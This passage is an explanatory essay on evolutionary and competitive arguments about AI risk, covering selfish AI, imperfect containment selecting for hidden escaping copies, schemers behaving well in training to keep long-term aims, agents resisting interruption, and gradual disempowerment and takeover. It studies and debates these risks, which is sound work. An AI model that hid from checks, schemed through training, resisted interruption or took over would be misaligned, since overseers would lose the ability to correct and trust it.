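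The argument also depends on what counts as selfish. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless can qualify. So can one that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper. Under a definition this broad, selfish AI is quite likely to spread, because a lot of commercially successful automation would qualify. It is harder to say whether AI that manipulates its overseers or resists removal will also spread, because that depends on how often such behaviour gives the AI an advantage and how often people catch it.

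### Whether cooperation could evolve instead

Evolution has also produced altruism. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with group members that failed to feed. Hendrycks examines the mechanisms biologists usually use to explain altruism and concludes that most would not make AI systems kind to people.

Reciprocity works as long as each side can repay the other, but Hendrycks thinks people would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves. Kin selection favours helping a relative if the relative's gain, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss, and AI systems are much more closely related to one another than to us. (Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete other groups, but a group of AI systems would gain from including people only if people contributed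 something.

Another objection is that capable systems might reason their way to morality. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, acting on them is good for humans, and the systems choose to act on them. His doubt about the last condition resembles Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

These arguments are most convincing for a future in which AI systems no longer need people. Until then, an AI system's fitness depends heavily on whether people want to use it, and some systems may spread because they treat their users well. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity might make sense for systems about as capable as a human. He also thinks people can counteract selection with better training objectives, internal checks that work like a conscience, and institutions that restrain selfish systems. His prediction applies if nobody makes these efforts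 or if they fail.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry developed the evolutionary argument further in *Evolvable AI*, which PNAS published in April 2026. Müller studies virus evolution, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist. They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of deployment can undergo natural selection.

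In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control copying. This already happens in AI research. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve prompts, the written instructions that people give a language model, by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, describes agents that edit their own code, test the variants and keep the changes that improve performance.

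In the ecosystem scenario, nobody controls copying, and variants become more common by spreading, persisting, stealing resources or evading restrictions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard selfish behaviour as the default there. They consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, though not safe.

Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which may also help the systems escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives this as a reason to expect more deception and more escapes. The comparison is convincing about what the systems will be able to do, but less convincing about what they will be inclined to do, because developers can select for obedience at the same time.

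Breeders can also miss rare failures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by how they behave in tests. If a model does something catastrophic in one task out of a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

Neither scenario requires human-level intelligence. The rabies virus cannot think, yet it alters the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Humans have weaknesses too, such as a taste for sugar, and Müller and colleagues think that current language models can already exploit our desire for affection and attention. A replicator can also do enormous harm without manipulating anyone. When cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, they made much of the planet hostile to the organisms already living there.

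Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that an efficiently self-replicating AI system would eventually divert resources vital to human survival, because it would need some of them itself. Efficient self-replication alone does not seem enough for this to happen. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades without coming close to it, partly because people patch the machines and delete the worms. The argument applies only to a system that can keep growing while people try to stop it.

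### Inheriting acquired traits

Biological evolution usually has to wait for random mutations to produce something useful, and what an animal learns during its life doesn't enter its genes. If it did, a pianist's children could be born able to play. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. It is routine for AI systems, because developers can write what a model has learned back into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They can also store it in an adapter, a small module attached to other copies, or merge two models into one. *Instrumental succession* also compares Lamarckian inheritance to a language model's initial training on human text, which makes people's habits of expression part of the model.

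AI systems could also borrow abilities from outside their own lineage. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to bacteria, which can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages, and to cancers, which use developmental programs already in the body's genome. An agent that can write software has access to a great deal of public code. If it lacked a way to copy itself to another server, it might find most of the code online and adapt the rest instead of having to evolve the ability from scratch.

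AI systems could adapt faster without adapting towards what people want. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian evolution, Lamarckian evolution and evolution that AI agents direct themselves. It compares them by growth regret, which is roughly the growth a population loses by not yet behaving in the best way for its environment. It concludes that greater capabilities may lead AI systems more quickly to the behaviour that mistaken objectives favour, without correcting the mistakes. For instance, if an evaluation rewards programs that merely appear to work, a system that is better at improving itself will produce convincing but broken programs sooner.

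Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's boldest suggestion is that evolvable AI could bring about a major transition in evolution, a rare change that creates new forms of heredity and new kinds of individual. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) puts the number of previous transitions at seven or eight in nearly four billion years. The three researchers qualify their suggestion by noting that humans still maintain the machines and that developers' deployment policies still prevent open-ended evolution. In April they also thought that no known agent could fully replicate itself, but by July they were citing experiments in which AI systems had done so.

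### Why imperfect containment selects for escape

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the PNAS article warns that any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, unless the control is perfect. To see why, suppose that in the worked example people remove 3% of the variant's visible copies in each generation, but a few copies carry a change that hides them from the check. Hidden copies then multiply at 1.02 times the original rival's rate, and visible ones at 0.989 times. Hiding therefore gives a copy an advantage of about 3.1% over visible copies of the same variant, more than the 2% advantage that first made the variant spread.

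The visible copies gradually disappear, and the people in charge may conclude that the check is working. Meanwhile, the hidden copies spread as if nobody were removing any. If they start at 0.1% of the population, they reach half of it in the same 349 generations. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics, and insects to pesticides, in much the same way.

*Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* describes a similar failure in a biological model, in which no organism escapes. In the model, a host favours microbes that have a particular trait. Cooperation evolved and stayed stable as long as the trait remained tied to helping the host. When the microbes could evolve to break this tie, they kept the trait but helped less. The host could no longer pick out the helpful microbes, so its control stopped being worthwhile and cooperation collapsed. An AI developer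 would be in the host's position if models came to pass its safety tests without being safe.

Containment can still work if people eliminate the visible forms before a hidden one appears. They eradicated smallpox, although Boudry points out in Quillette that it is the only infectious disease they have eradicated after centuries of effort. The chance of escape depends on how many variants arise and how hard the check is to evade. Developers can influence both, for example by limiting the number of copies in use and running several independent tests.

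### Selection inside training

Selection can also act on the motives within a single model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025 by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research, treats a model's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, including motives, that influence it in different situations. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to behaviour that scores highly and weakens the rest. In Mallen and Shlegeris's words, we should therefore expect patterns that "lead to behavior that causes those cognitive patterns to be selected".

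Hendrycks illustrates the process with a story. In 1908, people in Paris gave a dog a steak for saving a child from drowning in the Seine. The dog went on to save more children and get more steaks, until people realised that it was pushing the children into the river. The steaks had reinforced all the behaviour that led to a rescue, including pushing children in.

Different motives can lead to the same score in training. A model trained to write software might aim to write good software, or it might aim for the high score itself. It might also have some unrelated long-term aim and write good software only because developers deploy models that score well. If all these motives lead to the same programs, the score does not favour any of them. Which motive the model ends up with then depends on other things, such as which one training produces most easily.

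Mallen and Shlegeris call a model a fitness-seeker if it wants the score or some other form of selection, and a schemer if it seeks selection for the sake of a long-term aim. A schemer's aim persists because it leads the model to behave well during training. If the model openly pursued the aim then, the developer would notice and train it away, but by behaving well it carries the aim into deployment. Selection could therefore produce the kind of planning system that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, even if the developer only ever rewarded good software.

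The difference between these motives may become visible only after training. In the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one contributor thinks it more likely than not that a fitness-seeker would behave in deployment much as it did in training, and considers misaligned schemers close to the worst case for a takeover. This is a breeder scenario, because the developer controls the score and decides which model to deploy. But the developer selects for behaviour, so the chosen model could have any motive that produces that behaviour.

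Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim that past scores determine everything. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, calls the model useful, especially in the short to medium term, but says its most important omission is reflection and deliberation. A system that thinks carefully about what it wants might change its motives in ways nobody could predict from its training. The model also can't be used to tell how common schemers are, because under it well-intentioned systems can score just as highly.

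### Limits on replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect imperfect control to select for AI systems that escape it, so they want people to keep complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce. In the abstract of their article, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they propose to "gate replication", treat model variants as genetic material and change selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. A person would have to approve any step by which a system deploys itself or moves to its own servers. Reviewers would trace the origins of adapters and merged models, making it harder for harmful traits to spread unnoticed between systems. Routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. Licences, staged releases and audits would support these measures.

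*Robot Evolution* made a similar proposal in 2021 for robots that evolve. The robots would reproduce only in a central facility, where people could limit their numbers, test the offspring and stop the process with a kill switch. Such a facility would be easier to guard than a language model, because robots need factories to reproduce, while anyone with a model's files can copy them.

Regulators would also have to know which systems need such controls, and Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends measuring safety across individual versions, accepted updates, longer trajectories and whole lineages. A developer that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. If each update lowers a model's refusal rate for harmful requests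 by 1% of its previous value, each change may be too small to notice, but after fifty updates the model refuses about 60% as often as it did at the start.

Developers who keep complete control of their agents would be at a disadvantage to companies that don't, because agents work more slowly when they have to wait for a person's approval before starting another copy.

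## The view that competition takes control away from people

An AI system that sets prices, grants loans or copies agents works more slowly if it has to wait for a person's approval. Some writers expect people to lose control for this reason alone, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

Suppose two airlines compete for a total profit of 100 a year. If staff approve every fare at both airlines, each earns 50. If only one airline lets an AI system set fares without approval, it can react faster and earns 70, leaving 30 for its rival. If both do, neither has an advantage and each earns 50. The owners also value their control over fares at 5 a year, so the table subtracts 5 from the profit of an airline that gives it up.

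| | Rival keeps approval | Rival hands fares to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Airline keeps approval | 50 | 30 |
| Airline hands fares to AI | 65 | 45 |

Each airline does better by handing over control of its fares whatever its rival does, so both end up with 45 instead of the 50 they could have had. They would keep control only if they valued it at more than 20. The owners may then hand over decisions about hiring, routes and maintenance one at a time. Each step seems to carry little risk because they can still correct a mistake through the decisions they have kept, but by the last few steps they have few such decisions left.

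People can hand over a decision without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates people's effective agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts them as permanently disempowered only if their score is low and they have no realistic way of regaining their influence. An airline that can return fare-setting to its staff next week has only delegated it. Taking it back is much harder if the airline has dismissed those staff and would go bankrupt while training new ones.

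*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) models how handing control to a tool can become permanent. A person and a tool divide up remembering, carrying out operations and setting policy, which includes choosing goals. If the person is unsure of the goal, and the tool is better at setting policy and no worse at the rest, results come fastest when the tool sets policy. To take this role back, the person would have to learn the tool's whole model of goals and methods, which is too large to learn with acceptable effort. This conclusion assumes the person minimises time and effort. Someone willing to accept slower or worse decisions could take the role back without matching the tool.

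### Ellul and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul described a similar process in *The Technological Society* (1954). By "technique" he meant all the methods that people have rationally developed for efficiency, including machines and ways of running an office. He thought that technique had become self-augmenting. Methods depend on one another, so a change in one forces changes in others, and the whole grows without anyone directing it.

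Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, describes Ellul's argument that people assume they already know what they want, so they stop discussing it and compare methods. They still talk about liberty and justice, but these words no longer affect what they do. The most efficient method is chosen, and the person who appears to choose it is only "a device for recording effects and results". Ellul added that a machine could do the same job.

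This claim is hard to test because almost any choice can be made to fit it. If people abandon a method that works very well, Ellul answers that they have found another point of view from which it is less efficient.

Winner calls it reverse adaptation when people adapt their ends to the means available. People who want to get about come to want a car, and then they need motorways and everything else that keeps cars running. Measurement has a similar effect. American schools prepared pupils for multiple-choice tests that computers could score, and Winner reports concern that writing skills were declining because the tests didn't measure them.

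In large technological systems, reverse adaptation can go further. Their parts depend on one another, so their managers try to control anything that might disrupt them, including the public's freedom to change its mind about what the system is for. A company that has built a costly power station, for instance, may advertise electric heaters so that demand matches its output. On this theory, freely chosen purposes become "a luxury that can no longer be permitted" beyond a certain level of development. Winner therefore thought the crucial question was "What governs?" rather than "Who governs?", as The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* recounts. By "what", he meant the requirements that would bind whoever held office.

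This process resembles biological evolution in that methods compete and nobody plans the result. But a gene spreads when its carriers leave more copies, whether or not anyone prefers them, while a technique spreads because people judge it more efficient. Engineers can also design a new technique from scratch. In Hendrycks's account, selection makes the AI systems more selfish, whereas Ellul and Winner describe a change in people and institutions that could happen even if the machines became no less obedient.

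Winner accepts that markets influence which inventions people develop and claims only that this influence may not be decisive. Yet competition fills a gap in the theory by explaining why people who do care about ends would still go along. MacInnes and colleagues, writing about rivalry between states, argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

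### Why institutions serve people

That line appears in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), the most detailed recent version of the argument. David Krueger, who warned in the Los Angeles Times about handing over power, co-wrote it. The paper begins with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and obey the law, which gives those in charge a reason to keep the population reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

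Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence on human work the more important reason, and the easier one to overlook because every society has had it. AI could end it by doing the work better and more cheaply. People would then also be less able to steer society deliberately, since a strike achieves little against an employer who can replace the strikers.

Most people can buy things because they earn money by doing useful work. Labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic, but its user decides what to calculate. AI may take over both kinds of task. Companies would have reasons to let it, because it is quick to copy, it doesn't tire, and employers pay no social security contributions for it. As workers and companies come to expect automation,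 they invest less in human skills, which makes people easier to replace.

Automated companies may also prefer to trade with one another, because their deals go through faster. Kulveit and colleagues take this point from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, and Stuart Russell, who call the result a "production web". An airline that kept staff in charge of fares could then lose suppliers as well as customers.

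People could gradually lose control without becoming poor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they cannot afford to survive. Kulveit and colleagues call such an outcome absolute disempowerment, but they also describe relative disempowerment, in which people live well on dividends or a basic income but have less and less say over what the economy produces. Redistribution could prevent absolute disempowerment without reducing the relative kind.

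Culture has depended on people because ideas compete for human attention and memory, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most cultural material, that limit weakens. Kulveit and colleagues cite an early example, Sydney, a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But Sydney spread because people found it entertaining, so it's a weak example of culture that no longer needs people.

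### A state that no longer taxes wages

Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 60 from taxes on wages and 40 from taxes on company profits. A school programme that costs 5 and raises wages by 10% would bring in an extra 6 in wage taxes, so the government would have a financial reason to fund it even if ministers didn't care about children.

AI systems then take over most of the work. The government still raises 100 in tax, but 10 now comes from wages and 90 from profits. The same programme now costs 5 and brings in only 1. Voters can still demand it, but the treasury no longer has a financial reason to fund it.

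Voters could also demand that the government share out the profits. This would keep them fed, but they would depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, since people would be relying on the state to correct the economy just as the state had less reason to listen to them. The companies that provide 90% of the revenue could also spend money to turn laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

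Protest would be the last resort. Governments have had to be careful in responding to it because soldiers and police officers come from the population and can refuse orders. AI-run surveillance and weapons would remove much of this risk, and might let a government stop unrest before it became serious. A country that chose not to automate its army and ministries might fall behind countries that automated theirs, so the most powerful states could be those whose citizens have the least influence.

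Kulveit and colleagues base their claim about taxes on rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the countries became democracies about two generations later. These cases suggest that a government's sources of income affect how it treats people, but not that they determine it. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to run the country, so its case doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither its citizens' money nor their work.

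### People acting on the AI's behalf

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments assume a system with a final goal. In *Instrumental succession*, Preston Estep of the Mind First Foundation objects that today's language models don't have one, because they serve the passing goals of millions of users. He compares such a model to a river, which always contains water, though the water keeps changing.

Yet AI companies do pursue nearly all the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. They guard their models against theft and interference, improve them, and raise money for chips and electricity, all for commercial reasons and regardless of what the model is disposed to do. Estep argues that the companies, with the AI's help, will gradually give the AI itself the disposition to pursue these goals and the power to act on it. He compares this to a car with two sets of controls, in which the self-driving system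 learns from everything the human driver does and takes over more of the driving until the steering wheel no longer works.

In Estep's account, people willingly give power to an AI, and there may never be any conflict. Yudkowsky and others instead imagine a takeover in which the system hides its intentions and then seizes power. If a disagreement about shutdown did arise late in the handover Estep describes, the AI might conclude that it had both the authority and the better judgement. Estep doesn't rule out a hostile takeover, but he thinks it might be unnecessary by then.

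Estep's main evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This shows a rapid handover of work, but it is weaker evidence of a loss of control, because engineers were still directing and reviewing what Claude wrote. Estep expects review to become hard to sustain once AI produces work that people cannot follow. The figures also don't show that a model learns to protect itself when a company protects it. Being guarded does not by itself teach a system to do this, so Estep needs to explain how a model would learn it. He suggests training, organisational practice and delegation, but he has not tested whether any of them has this effect.

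Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve people's influence over institutions. Estep recommends that people merge with AI, and that the major AI systems merge into one, which would end the competition between them. He argues that a single system without rivals would have no further reason to expand. Bostrom's paperclip maker is a counterexample, since it would keep gathering resources even without rivals. Estep could answer that a system without a final goal would not behave this way, but if he were wrong, people would have no rival system to turn to after the merger.

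### Ownership, votes and oversight

People will presumably still own the companies, elect the governments and write the laws, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that ownership alone does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows the danger of owning the wrong assets, so it is less worrying for someone who owns shares in the AI companies. The power the aristocrats lost also went to other people rather than to machines.

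Votes and laws could also remain in place but lose their effect. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing ones mean. A law could require human approval for important decisions, but the more profit it cost companies, the more reason they would have to get round it. Institutions can check one another, as when a state regulates a market, but their influence over one another can also work against people. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes.

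AI might also strengthen oversight. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at the speed of the systems around them, along with better forecasting and faster democratic procedures. But people may need yet more AI to check whether a delegate represents them faithfully. Unless they understand the delegate well enough to dismiss it, relying on it would hand over another decision rather than extend their control.

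### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they portray people as passive, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, writers have gone on strike over AI, and opponents have tried to sabotage it by corrupting training data. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, and he thinks a "global and permanent" loss of influence is unlikely to follow the same course everywhere.

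Jedlička is right that the argument needs a better account of conflict. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, but their answer relies heavily on companies shaping opinion and AI-run security forces suppressing revolt. Jedlička's historical cases are better evidence that people resist than that they succeed, and he concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social rupture between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and those it has displaced.

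A writers' strike puts pressure on studios because they need writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of dependence on people to disappear. People would therefore have the most power to resist while AI still does relatively little of the work, but that is also when they would have the least evidence that they need to.

### Missing measurements

Nobody has yet measured this drift away from human control. The nearest long-running indicator that Kulveit and colleagues cite, labour's share of output, has barely moved. They can reply that their argument predicts a fall only once AI can replace people broadly. In their simplified projection, which draws on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If so, stable or rising wages are neither much reassurance nor evidence for the theory. Estimates of the overall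 risk are personal judgements. Critch, for example, sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much those systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for how well an institution serves people, and that nobody yet knows the thresholds at which people would lose effective influence. Such measures could also mislead in the way Winner described. If regulators counted human approvals, a company could satisfy them by paying someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

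## The view that people direct AI as breeders and engineers

Companies still decide which AI models to train, release and withdraw. As long as they do, AI systems can vary and inherit traits without becoming dangerous, because the people choosing between them can keep the harmless ones. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, give the most careful version of this argument. (Simon Friederich is also a philosopher, and the journal Philosophical Studies published the paper in 2025.)

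Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's premise that AI development, like dog breeding, meets the three conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects selfish AI because evolution has made most wild animals selfish, but people don't choose which wild animals breed, as they do with dogs. In an appendix, he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs but greatly affects what it produces.

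### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that populations can be more or less Darwinian. He places them in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully copies resemble their originals, whether small changes in design cause small changes in fitness, and how far an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Typical animal populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but don't mutate.

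AI development differs from evolution in the wild in four main ways:

| | Evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and sexual recombination | Partly trial and error, partly changes that developers make on purpose |
| Size of the steps | Mostly small | Sometimes a redesign from scratch |
| Inheritance | Mostly from parents | Also from rival companies and shared code |
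| Choice of what to copy | Nobody chooses | People choose, with some idea of the consequences |

The row on inheritance is less reassuring than it looks, because useful traits can still spread when companies copy one another's improvements. Boudry and Friederich argue that this copying weakens selection by mixing the lines of descent, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat it as a reason to expect faster adaptation. Copying does make it harder to tell which lineage is doing best.

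The argument therefore depends mainly on the last row, which Boudry and Friederich also consider the most important. They think people's choice of what to keep matters even more than their ability to design improvements. If a developer made 1,000 random changes to a chatbot and kept whichever version was most polite, it would become more polite even though nobody had designed the change.

### Domestication

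Biologists usually define domestication by control of reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich do the same. People have domesticated a population if they decide which of its members have offspring. Animals that escape and breed on their own become feral. Most house cats live with people but choose their own mates, so many biologists regard them as only partly domesticated.

The paper's main example is dogs, many kinds of which people have bred to be meek and obedient. Owners often put down a dog that attacks people, or at least prevent it from breeding. This selection can be as harsh as selection in the wild, but it works against selfishness. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat AI similarly, weeding out systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for dominance. They point out that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, did not produce its successor by competing with other models in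 the wild. AI systems now do much more of the work of building their successors, as the figures on Claude's share of Anthropic's code suggest, but the company still decides what to release.

Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have also bred dogs to fight, and some of these dogs are dangerous even to their owners. An army that selected AI systems for lethality would have domesticated them in the technical sense, because it would control which ones it copied. The argument is about who decides what AI becomes, so it is reassuring only if those people want something harmless.

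Boudry and Friederich also object to describing bred traits as selfish. The genes of cocker spaniels spread because people like floppy ears, so one could say that the genes manipulate breeders into copying them. That description, though not strictly wrong, adds nothing to the explanation that people find the dogs cute, and it gives no reason to expect spaniels to take control from their owners. The same objection applies to Hendrycks's broad definition of selfish AI.

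A system that understood how people choose AI systems might hide its selfishness to be chosen. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish system would want to do this, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For evolution to have produced it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever reacting effectively. They set aside other catastrophes involving deceptive AI because natural selection would not have caused them.

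This defends Boudry and Friederich's claim about evolution, but it leaves out the case Mallen and Shlegeris describe, in which training gives a model a long-term aim within a single generation. Boudry and Friederich admit that it would be "a small consolation" that natural selection was not to blame for such a catastrophe.

They argue similarly about AI systems that improve themselves. A superintelligent system would presumably plan its own development instead of relying on blind trial and error, so they expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence grows. This may well be right, but planning protects people only if they do it themselves, and by then they would no longer be in control.

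### Safety in competitive markets

Hendrycks expects competition to override developers' preferences. Boudry and Friederich respond that two technologies, air travel and nuclear power, became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light led to costly settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, although critics predicted that companies would cut corners to build cheap reactors. Regulation also contributed to safety in both industries.

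The two philosophers discuss two ways in which AI differs from a nuclear reactor. It has far more uses, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few well-understood failures such as a loss of coolant. Engineers also often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. On the first point, they reply that a system with many uses will face many tests and rules, and they see no reason why these would together favour selfishness. On the second, they note that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but farmers still chose which plants and animals to breed.

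A third difference is who suffers when something goes wrong. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, and the public hears about it. If an AI agent helps its owner by deceiving a competitor or breaking into someone else's server, the owner may be pleased, and the victim may never find out. Consumer choice then gives the developer much less reason to make the product safe, so safety depends more on regulators and courts.

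In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case without relying on biology. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must change how they work before they can make full use of it. They also argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important decisions, so one that took its instructions disastrously literally would fail before then. Operators could also control a system with imperfect goals by restricting its access, monitoring it and building in fail-safes.

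This is a good answer to Wiener's worry about a machine that faithfully carries out a bad instruction, but a weaker one to the worry about a system that does well in minor tasks because that is how it gets important ones. Trials can also cause harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a capability test.

### What engineers select

Boudry and Friederich discuss which systems people copy. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, examines the development process in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) and argues that selection there works mostly on parts and methods. He points out that an animal either survives to reproduce or doesn't, so every animal alive descends from an unbroken line of survivors. Training instead adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors on a task. Researchers then keep the designs, datasets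 and training procedures that give useful results. A model doesn't need to stay in existence to be rewarded at any point in this process.

What counts as one AI system is often unclear. A single application may use dozens of models for a few seconds each, and many copies of a deployed model may all receive an update based on what any of them encountered. Knowledge and skills persist in such an arrangement without any individual system persisting. Drexler therefore expects AI to show "responsive agency" by default, meaning that it applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task. He adds that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that a system can reason about a goal without acting on it.

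Still, developers select whole models for usefulness when they decide which to release. A long-running agent that lets itself be interrupted may finish fewer tasks than one that doesn't. If developers reward finished tasks and don't penalise resistance to interruption, training could favour that resistance even though persistence was never an objective. In a note, Drexler acknowledges that self-preserving behaviour could still arise through reinforcement learning, imitation of people or economic pressure. He considers such behaviour easier to correct than an animal's drives, because it would result from particular design choices.

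He also thinks the worry about rogue agents distracts from a more likely danger. People choose AI systems that please them, much as social media companies chose algorithms that held users' attention, and such systems could erode people's judgement without disobeying them. To reduce the risks, he proposes dividing large projects so that some AI systems draft plans, others criticise those plans and others carry out limited tasks, while people choose between the plans. This would keep people in charge only if they could resist the competitive pressure to drop the human step, which the airlines in the earlier example could not do.

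In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces goals back to the precariousness of life. He notes that a river does nothing to refill itself in a drought, whereas a thirsty animal looks for water. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or they die, and natural selection has given them internal proxies for that danger, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Language models produce text for others and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen sees nothing that could give them a drive for self-preservation.

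Heylighen also rejects both of Bostrom's theses, using what AI researchers call the frame problem. In the real world, too many things interact for any machine to work out the value of every outcome. Even 24 yes-or-no factors can combine in about 16.8 million ways, and 240 in about 10⁷². He concludes that no physical computer could maximise a realistic utility function, and that to know what is relevant, a system needs human values, which language models absorb from text.

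This is a serious objection to Omohundro's perfectly consistent maximiser. It is much weaker against the coffee robot, which only has to predict that it cannot deliver the coffee once it is switched off. People cannot compute complete utility functions either, but most still save some money for whatever they may want later.

Computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to evolutionary language on moral grounds. In *Engineering and Responsibility*, a short post from 2025, she dislikes applying biological metaphors to things people engineer, because the power to engineer them brings a kind of responsibility that true evolution does not. A company that releases a harmful model is responsible for that decision in a way that nobody is responsible for the rabies virus. This responsibility doesn't make a loss of control any less likely, since people can be responsible for things they failed to foresee,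 but it does count against treating the loss as inevitable. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't treat it as inevitable, since they want regulators to restrict what developers may release.

### The exchange in PNAS

In their PNAS article of April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, much as Boudry and Friederich had distinguished domestication from going feral. But Müller and colleagues thought the comparison with domestic animals was falsely reassuring. Boudry answered their objections at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and then condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS. Müller and colleagues replied in the journal on 2 July 2026, and Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?*

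Boudry and the PNAS article differ on how close current research is to the ecosystem scenario. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on programming problems. The PNAS article presents such techniques as gradually moving towards uncontrolled evolution. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests, and that success on those tests largely determines which agents are used to produce new versions. He is right that this is still breeding, but people no longer approve each new version, so their control depends on how well the tests measure what they want.

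#### Many breeders or an ecology

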